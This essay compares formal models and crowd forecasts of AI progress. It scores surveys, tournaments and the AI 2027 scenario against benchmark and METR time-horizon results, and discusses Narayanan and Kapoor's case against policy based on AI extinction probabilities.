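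Its remaining objection matters most for combining, because a system that copies the market adds nothing to a mixture that already includes the market. In an earlier round, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. In *The copier line*, the pseudonymous blogger Dominus (2026) checked every ForecastBench entrant with enough resolved market questions. After allowing for the number of entrants, none reliably beat the price it had received. Cassi AI's system and the superforecaster median came closest, so the superforecasters had not clearly beaten the market either.

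*ForecastGym* (2026), another test of AI forecasters, measured mixtures directly. It averaged the forecasts of four AI models and blended the result with the market price:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Four AI models, averaged | 0.219 |
| Half AI models, half market | 0.189 |
| One fifth AI models, four fifths market | 0.179 |
| Market alone | 0.176 |

The Bates and Granger formula explains why blending did not help. With a gap in accuracy this large, the weaker source should get no weight once the correlation between the two sources' errors passes about 0.90. These scores imply that the errors of the AI models and the market have a correlation of about 0.92. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because all forecasters of a yes-or-no event share the error that comes from chance.

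Mixtures of AI systems have the same limits. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the strongest general-purpose AI models make closely correlated forecasts. The best way to allocate five forecasts per question was to split them among four models rather than take all five from the strongest. But variety cannot make up for poor forecasts. Wilson reports that in Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question, while the ten best bots lost by only 0.26.

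Results for mixtures of people and AI vary with the method. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a 2024 experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues found that AI models became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast, but that simply averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a contest to predict the success of new ventures, in which combining the best human with the best AI model did not improve the forecasts, and adding weaker forecasters to strong ones usually made them worse.

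*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments on people working with AI, most of them not about forecasting. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. People in such experiments often have to decide case by case when to trust the AI. Averaging model and crowd forecasts with fixed weights avoids that decision.

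In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment favours "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". But the two may make the same mistakes on questions about AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. If so, adding AI systems to a human crowd would do little to correct its forecasts of AI, even if the combination forecasts elections well.

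### An illustration with time horizons

METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete four times out of five, is a small example of where a formal model and a crowd forecast could be combined. When LEAP's survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Earlier that month, the AI Futures Project had published Kokotajlo's estimate that time horizons were doubling every four months. At that pace, the record would double about 2.1 times by the end of December, reaching about 6.4 hours (1.5 × 2^2.1). According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the LEAP panel's median forecasts for the same date were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters.

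For a quantity that grows exponentially, the natural average is the geometric mean, √(6.4 × 3.5) ≈ 4.7 hours, which is equivalent to averaging the number of doublings each side expected. This combined forecast corresponds to a doubling time of about five months. The panel's 3.5 hours implies one doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend for 2019 to 2025. So the two sides could have reached different forecasts by extrapolating from different periods of the same data.

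On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This nearly matched the panel's year-end forecast with almost eight months to go. Restarting the four-month trend from the new record gives about 12 hours by the end of the year, and even the seven-month trend gives 6.7. Averaging the original forecasts could not have corrected for this, because both started from a record that was out of date within three weeks.

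In August, the Mythos preview was still the newest entry on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on those tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used new, harder tasks and put the longest 50% horizon of any public model at 27 hours. In METR's original study, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. If that ratio still holds, 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours. The combined forecast and the trend would then be about equally close to that figure, each within 20%, while the panel's forecast would be about a third too low.

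*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites a far higher estimate for September, 26.7 hours, which comes from converting scores on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks into METR's 80% horizon. Naam thinks such figures greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, but the forecasts were about METR's benchmark. If 26.7 hours is right for that benchmark, both original forecasts were much too low, and averaging the trend forecast with the panel's made it less accurate.

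## The case for giving little weight to either

Combining forecasts helps only if at least one of them contains useful information. Some people doubt that any forecast does on the largest questions about AI. The best-known statement of this view is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024).

They argue only that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They do not object to such estimates as an academic exercise, or to companies using them. But a government has to justify its decisions to the people they disadvantage. If it restricts the open release of AI models because of a forecast, the developers who lose out can reasonably ask where the number came from.

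### Three ways to justify a probability

A forecaster can first point to similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car insurance a different choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. Political events are harder to classify. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose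 control of it.

The usual reply, which Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) record, is that every event is unique in some way, depending on how one defines the class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree. They also largely agree with Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), which argues that people can sensibly give probabilities to one-off events. But the reply gives little support to extinction estimates, because nobody can check whether the record of extinct animals helps to predict what AI will do, the way forecasters can test the record of failed negotiations on new ones.

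A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI. Models such as biological anchors rest on much shakier assumptions and do not address loss of control. Carlsmith's six premises do, but their probabilities are his own judgments.

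Without a reference class or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In the XPT, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another and could earn money for succeeding, but few changed their minds. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, their written reasons were mostly speculation about what an AI might do, not based on any quantitative model.

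### Why scores cannot separate 1% from 3%

A record of accurate forecasts could show whom to believe, but scores are very insensitive to differences between small probabilities. Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, each about a different rare event. One always says 1% and the other always says 3%. Their Brier scores on each question are:

| Forecast | Event does not happen | Event happens |
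|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.9409 |

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says 1% beats one who says 3% by 0.0008 each time an event doesn't happen and trails by 0.0392, or 49 times as much, each time one does. The 1% forecaster therefore scores better overall if fewer than one event in 50 happens. If the true chance is 3%, there is a 54% chance that none of the first 20 events happens (0.97²⁰), which would put the 1% forecaster ahead even though the 3% forecast was right.

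The better forecaster needs about 300 questions on independent events to have a 95% chance of the better score if each event's true chance is 1%, and about 800 if it is 3%. Few forecasting questions concern events this unlikely. If one in twenty did, and the two forecasters agreed on all the others, a tournament would need at least 6,000 questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach much larger numbers with a different example, in which one forecaster gives the true probability of every event and another does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take on the order of a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better Brier score. This figure is so high partly because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so one can score better by luck. If both answered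 the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. That is still far more than anyone will answer, so the conclusion still holds.

A related argument is weaker. Some platforms use a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who forecasts 0% for something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this leads unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range. But the score rewards reporting the mean, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% should report 1%, which isn't an exaggeration because it is that person's overall estimate of the risk.

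The XPT rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts, so that forecasts could be scored without waiting for outcomes. This method has worked about as well as ordinary scoring on some questions, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. It works less well when nobody has much evidence, because copying the last published median becomes the easiest way to predict other people's answers.

### Dates for AGI

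The arrival of AGI is a less extreme case than extinction, because forecasters can follow related trends and people may one day be able to score the forecasts. But an April 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues, drafted largely by language models and checked by researchers, found serious gaps in the methods. No forecast of AGI's arrival has yet resolved. An earlier analysis of 95 predictions about AI could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed.

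The models have had little independent testing either. Small teams built the influential AGI models, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce their results, whereas competing groups have spent decades refining forecasts of the weather and the economy. The errors that titotal and others found in the *AI 2027* model suggest that more checking would be worthwhile. Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry worked to meet, and forecasts that AGI will arrive soon may likewise attract investment that speeds its arrival.

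The review rates specific AGI dates and forecasts of economic impact as low in robustness, and rates the growth of computing power, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier dates as high. These ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they have been. The high rating for the shift looks generous, given how much forecasters read each other's work. Still, someone can distrust any particular median year and accept that computing power is growing.

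### Forecasts one year ahead

Most of these objections do not apply to a forecast of next year's benchmark scores or revenue. The forecaster can use earlier years as a reference class, extend a trend, and check the result within months. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasting AI milestones is worthwhile, and that someone who has predicted past milestones well will probably predict later ones well.

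Their remaining objection is that an accurate forecast may not matter much. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the forecast because the question depended on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they did not think passing those exams would show whether AI could replace workers.

Sarma and colleagues give further reasons to be careful with benchmarks. In one study, GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from a widely used test 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. The version of one model that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the version it released. A policymaker can therefore trust a forecast of a benchmark score and still learn little from it about jobs. These problems matter less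 for forecasts of revenue, which at least measures what customers pay. Anyone who rejects one-year forecasts altogether has to show that they do no better than a naive guess, which can be tested on resolved questions.

### Planning without a date

People who distrust long-range forecasts still have to plan. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) criticises "predict-then-act" planning, in which governments rank risks by likelihood and impact and then prepare for the worst ones. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the disease, as happened with COVID-19. The UK's national assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, including much of what people fear from AI.

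Their alternative is to rate government actions across a wide range of scenarios, without having to estimate how likely any scenario is. They take four kinds of threat: biological attacks using AI, cyberattacks using AI, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. For each, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They then rate the actions in each scenario. A "no-regret" rule, for example, counts the scenarios in which an action would help without serious side effects.

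In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most ranking rules. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to stop the crisis. Mobilising institutions could do so in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use. The team had rated only 13 of 65 possible actions, each at most twice, and treats the rankings as tentative.

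Governments can also wait for early indicators. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can demonstrably do, and help for workers on observed effects on jobs and wages. One trigger they suggest for rethinking longer timelines is an AI that completes multi-week software projects by itself. METR's 27-hour time horizon from November 2026 is still less than one working week. But they also warn against automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and other once-remarkable thresholds, and none of these alone changed policy dramatically. Some preparations will also take too long to be useful if AGI arrives within a few years.

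In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor propose policies that should help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They extend the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), favouring screening synthetic biology orders and testing the security of hospitals and power grids over restricting what AI companies release. They concede that governments have been bad at this kind of work. One of their reasons for opposing restrictions is that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. This trend can be measured, and their policy depends on it continuing.

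### The probability implied by a decision

The most common reply is that a government still acts on a probability even if it refuses to state one. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage in a catastrophe. It is worth buying if the chance of the catastrophe is above 1%, so a government that turns it down is acting as if the chance were lower.

This reply works against several of the alternatives. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. They also want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their 2024 essay answered that uncertainty cuts both ways, so policies should also help if the risk is high. These two requirements sometimes conflict. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute paper, Narayanan and Kapoor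 accept that releasing models openly could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but they cautiously recommend open release anyway, which makes sense only if that danger is not too likely.

Scenario planning also has hidden probabilities. If planners count every scenario equally, the result depends on which scenarios they include. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of 15 scenarios in an earlier US planning exercise involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards it. They try to limit the problem by choosing the features in advance. *Radical Optionality* (2026) argues for building government capacity before anyone knows what advanced AI will do, but it still assumes a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years.

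But the reply does not show that published forecasts are accurate. The fact that a decision depends on whether the risk exceeds 1% is not evidence about whether it does. Some policies are also worth their cost even if the catastrophe never comes, so they can be justified without a probability. Better hospital security, for example, is useful against ordinary criminals.

### What a wide range can settle

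Some decisions can be made even when forecasts vary widely. The XPT medians of 0.38% and 3% fall on either side of the 1% threshold, so whether to buy the $1 billion safeguard depends on which median is used. If the safeguard cost $100 million, the threshold would be 0.1%, and buying it would be justified under either median. This assumes that the forecasts are informative, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

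80,000 Hours compares the situation to an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode. A sensible passenger would not ignore the warning just because the other 70% disagree. The comparison works well for easy precautions, such as taking another flight, but less well for halting a technology that many people want. A warning from 30% of experts is also not the same as a 30% chance of disaster. For AGI, a range from the late 2020s to 2050 is a good reason to start training government specialists now, but not a basis for choosing when a law should take effect.

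Narayanan and Kapoor would rather experts stated their fears in words than in numbers. Evidence from geopolitical forecasting counts against this. Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that replacing numbers with phrases or a few broad categories made forecasts less accurate, and a co-author, Jeffrey Friedman, said that precision helped most with very rare events such as mass atrocities. But mass atrocities have happened many times, so researchers could check those forecasts. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert judgment may be the best evidence available but recommends expressing uncertainty in other ways alongside probabilities.

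Forecasters can also make a long-range view easier to test by asking what it implies about the next few years. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% probably expects more serious AI-enabled cyberattacks by 2030 than someone who puts it at one in a million. If the attacks do not come, the first person should explain why. But a forecaster could be right about cyberattacks and wrong about extinction, and XPT results so far show no correlation between short-range accuracy and long-range views. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check again when the XPT's 2030 questions resolve, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*.

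## Which came closer on AI capability questions

In recent years, researchers have already scored several sets of predictions about what AI would soon be able to do, mostly on benchmarks. The crowds usually expected too little progress, though some missed by far more than others and one was nearly right. There is less evidence about modellers' accuracy, because they rarely published forecasts of the same benchmarks in advance.

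### Forecasts scored by 2023

The oldest set of forecasts comes from the 2016 survey of AI researchers, which also asked about 32 narrow tasks. For each task, respondents gave the number of years until AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do it. In February 2023, a post for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compared the median answers with what had happened. The answers implied that AI should have mastered about nine of the tasks by then, and the author judged that it had mastered ten.

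The researchers' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. They would have scored worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29), so they had the overall pace about right. They were less good at predicting which tasks AI would manage first. Giving all 32 tasks the same 28% chance, the average that their answers implied, would have scored 0.22, which is almost as good. AI advanced faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Some of the verdicts on whether AI had managed a task are debatable, and the author reversed two after a reader objected, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

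Forecasts from 2021 were less accurate. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, tracked predictions of benchmark scores until 2023, including scores on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated the scores and had thought results that high very unlikely. By the second year, the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

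A larger test began in 2019, when the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament with prize money and 111 questions about AI. By June 2023, 69 had resolved. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked the crowd for bias by finding the percentile of its forecast at which each true answer fell. If a crowd is unbiased and judges its own uncertainty well, the answers should be spread evenly across the percentiles, with a tenth below the 10th percentile and half below the median.

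The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. These biases cancelled out, so Prieto found no sign of bias across all the resolved questions taken together. Some of the questions about computing power and papers have little to do with progress in AI. One measure of computing power came from a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. The number of new papers over six months can depend on when conferences set their deadlines.

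The crowd was not very accurate on either kind of question. On Metaculus's logarithmic score, higher is better, and a forecaster who treats every allowed value as equally likely gets zero. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site, and about 30% of the forecasts scored zero or less. When the crowd's median was too high, it was usually far too high, with the answer falling below the crowd's 10th percentile more than half the time. Most of these forecasts came due before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the scores mainly show how well people predicted an earlier period of AI.

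### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half domain experts, went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written explanations that helped others forecast better. Participants made their last changes on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

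By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of these concerned AI benchmarks or competitions. Among the benchmarks, MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The fourth question concerned gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability participants had given to each actual outcome, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

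| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score would be (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts' would be 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score.

Prieto's test shows roughly how unusual the averages are if each figure is read as the chance of a result at least that good. For an unbiased forecaster, these chances would average about 50% over many questions. If the four questions were independent, such a forecaster would average 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about once in 1,000 attempts, and 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about once in 25. But the questions were not independent, because advances in the same language models raised several of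 the scores. If all four counted as one surprise, the odds would be nearer one in ten for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts. The superforecasters clearly did worse on AI, but the evidence that either group has a lasting bias is weaker than it would be if the four misses were independent.

The experts' advantage on AI may come more from optimism than from knowledge. Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology, and there the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their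 forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants with two simple formal models, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either model. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to around the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change model, but it did not beat the trend model.

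This result is often relevant to the choice between models and crowds, but it covers all 38 questions together. Many of them concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, and both simple rules do well on those. The no-change rule can't have done well on MATH or MMLU, where scores rose by more than the participants expected. Trend extrapolation's accuracy on benchmarks would depend on whether the line was fitted to percentages or log-odds. Extrapolation's overall win is therefore good evidence about forecasting in general, but little evidence about AI benchmarks.

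### A crowd that follows AI closely

The crowd that came closest on AI benchmarks pays unusual attention to AI. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict how AI would change by the end of that year, and 421 people answered. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of these had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

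Five questions were about benchmarks related to AI research: RE-Bench, FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check), SWE-bench Verified (real software faults), Cybench (tasks from professional hacking contests) and OSWorld (simple jobs on a desktop computer). The starting scores include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open. The last column shows how many of the respondents who gave an 80% range had the result inside it.

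| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

Epoch AI judged the median forecast about right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, leaving Cybench as the one clear miss. It later corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the error there to about 13 percentage points. On the log-odds scale, the median was half a step too high on SWE-bench Verified, about 0.6 of a step too low on OSWorld and a full step too low on Cybench. The errors went in both directions, unlike those in the XPT. Predicting no change would have been further off on all five benchmarks.

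The 80% ranges were even better than the medians. On average, 81% of them contained the result, almost exactly the intended share. Only about 130 to 150 people gave a valid range for each benchmark, and they may have been the more careful respondents. The OSWorld figure may also predate the correction.

Some of the accuracy was luck. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before o3 and about 10% above it afterwards, and combining the two sets of forecasts produced the near-perfect overall median. The starting figure of 24% was OpenAI's own measurement, but Epoch AI measured o3 at no more than 18.7% and used its own tests to resolve the forecasting question. On RE-Bench, the result comes only from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and a newer model might have scored higher.

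Respondents' written reasons help explain their largest underestimate, on Cybench, and their largest overestimate, on SWE-bench Verified. Some who guessed low on Cybench relied on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected companies to train their models for a benchmark they liked to advertise, and expected scores to keep climbing quickly through the middle of the range. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is unsure why scores stopped at 81%.

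Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for a higher rating in cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Respondents had doubted that AI could give much help to people without expertise in such weapons. The outcomes depended partly on OpenAI's decisions about its own rules, and it dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the year ended.

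People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be chance. This crowd more likely did well because it was familiar with AI than because it expected human-level machines soon. It also had an easier task than the XPT's participants, since it forecast a single year and could see models far more capable than those of 2022.

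### LEAP's benchmark forecasts

LEAP's panelists had seen the same models and more, but they still expected too little progress. In the panel's first surveys, in 2025, the median expert thought AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public said 50%, according to Murphy and colleagues. About 23% of experts expected a score of at least 90% by then, which Murphy and colleagues counted as saturating the benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* puts the share of the public who expected this at 6%.

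The record reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. Both forecasts were higher than most panelists', but AI passed 32% a year early.

A change to the benchmark complicates the comparison. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems on 12 June 2026. An AI can't reliably score on a problem with a wrong answer, so part of the jump from 40% to 94% may reflect the corrections rather than better models. When the panel made its forecasts, nobody knew that errors limited the achievable score. But the corrections would have to explain a very large part of the increase for the median expert's forecast of 75% for 2030 to look reasonable.

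The panel missed by a similar margin on programming. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked its panel to forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult coding problems. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, so the 2026 answer will be at least that high. Todd, who had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, puts the record at the end of 2025 higher, at 53%.

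These percentages come from only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the panelists answered, the best models had each solved one, and the median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two. With 15 problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so an equally capable model could plausibly have scored 20% on another set. The reader also noted that earlier models had solved three of the problems between them, so only two of GPT-5.2's five were new. The experts' forecasts were too low, but comparing 33% in 2025 with 33% in 2030 overstates their error.

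Panelists disagreed widely about this benchmark. A quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, nearly double the median expert's figure. A pooled forecast that gave more weight to people with good records on AI questions might have done better, but in 2025 LEAP was too new to have such records.

### A proof decades early

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. According to Todd, their median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of those problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. In November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. The maintainers of the proof-checking language Lean certified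 the proof.

The first solution came 21 months after the survey, while the median researcher had expected it to take about 30 years. An early arrival does not by itself show that the forecast was poor, because a median leaves a 50% chance of the event coming sooner. If the researchers thought the solution was equally likely to come in each year until it was found, a median of 30 years implies a probability of about 4% within 21 months (1 − 0.5^(1.75/30)). One such event could happen by chance, but crowds also thought many other results unlikely, and these surprises were all in the same direction.

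Researchers in the 2016 survey had been even more doubtful. The median respondent expected AI to take 35 years to win the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, and 50 years to produce theorems worthy of the best journals.

LEAP's experts came closer than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) dates their question to August and September 2025. The question also counted cases in which AI substantially helped people. The median expert put the chance at 60% by 2040, while a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%. Because of the Clay Mathematics Institute's waiting period, those who gave a very low chance for 2027 may still get excellent scores, whatever they believed about AI's ability.

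People who followed the benchmarks closely missed this too. Todd, who was optimistic about FrontierMath by the panel's standards, gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. Todd had expected a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding new ideas. Extrapolating FrontierMath scores would not have settled the matter, because the trend doesn't show which score corresponds to an original proof. The same difficulty arises in choosing a threshold for the biological anchors model and the AI Futures Model.

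Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the result when he made his forecast in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

### Grading *AI 2027*

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, is the most thorough attempt to score a set of forecasts linked to a formal model. *AI 2027* is a story about the near future that includes many numerical predictions. For each one the project could check, it estimated a pace multiplier, where 1 means that progress matched the story's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the story's pace.

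The story, published in April 2025, has AI rapidly improving itself throughout 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the process runs from the end of 2027 to mid 2029. The modellers also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, and after allowing for that they get mid 2028 to mid 2030.

The 65% depends on how the project weighted the predictions. It grouped them into categories and then combined the categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project prefers the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which it considers a less central sign of progress than what AI can do. That choice is reasonable, but the project made it after the results were known. Todd reports that later in 2026 the project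 estimated that events had moved at 70% to 90% of the story's pace.

Several of the individual grades also required judgment:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the story had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid 2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
- The speed-up of research from AI was behind schedule mainly because the project had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Its measurements changed more than the world did.
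- Computing power was mostly on schedule, but companies reveal so little about their training runs that the project describes its uncertainty about the largest one as extremely wide.

The time horizon is the measure most closely tied to the project's formal model, and how well the forecast did depends on whether we score the model's correct output or the graph that readers saw, which contained an error. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation among those in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story. But it grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph.

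Even the better grade is little evidence for or against the model's accelerating growth, the feature critics disputed most. Under the model's central settings, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, so the first two doublings take 8.6 months in total, compared with 9 months under ordinary exponential growth. That difference is too small for any measurement at the end of 2025 to have detected.

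The end of 2026 is a better test. By then, the same typical simulation has an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. The record for public models was about 5.4 hours according to METR's November results, or 26.7 hours on the highest estimate for September. The simulation is therefore too high by a factor of about 22 on the lower figure and 4.5 on the higher one. LEAP's spring forecast of about 3.5 hours is too low by a factor of 1.5 on the lower figure and 7.6 on the higher one. The crowd was much closer than the simulation if the lower figure is right, but further off if the higher one is. The crowd also made its forecast a year later than the modellers, with far more recent data.

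This simulation represents the fast history in the story, which was not the modellers' central forecast. They had always given substantial probability to slower histories, so its failure counts against the fast history and only partly against the model that produced it. The story is hard to score for the same reason. It describes the course of events its authors thought single most likely, which Todd notes was earlier than their median.

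### Hedging between two trends

Todd's scorecard shows that a well-informed person can follow the trends and still underestimate progress. Todd scored five formal forecasts. Three results fell within the stated ranges, and two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were far above them. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster growth seen since 2024 would last or progress would return to its earlier pace. Todd's forecasts were often about halfway between the two, but the faster growth continued.

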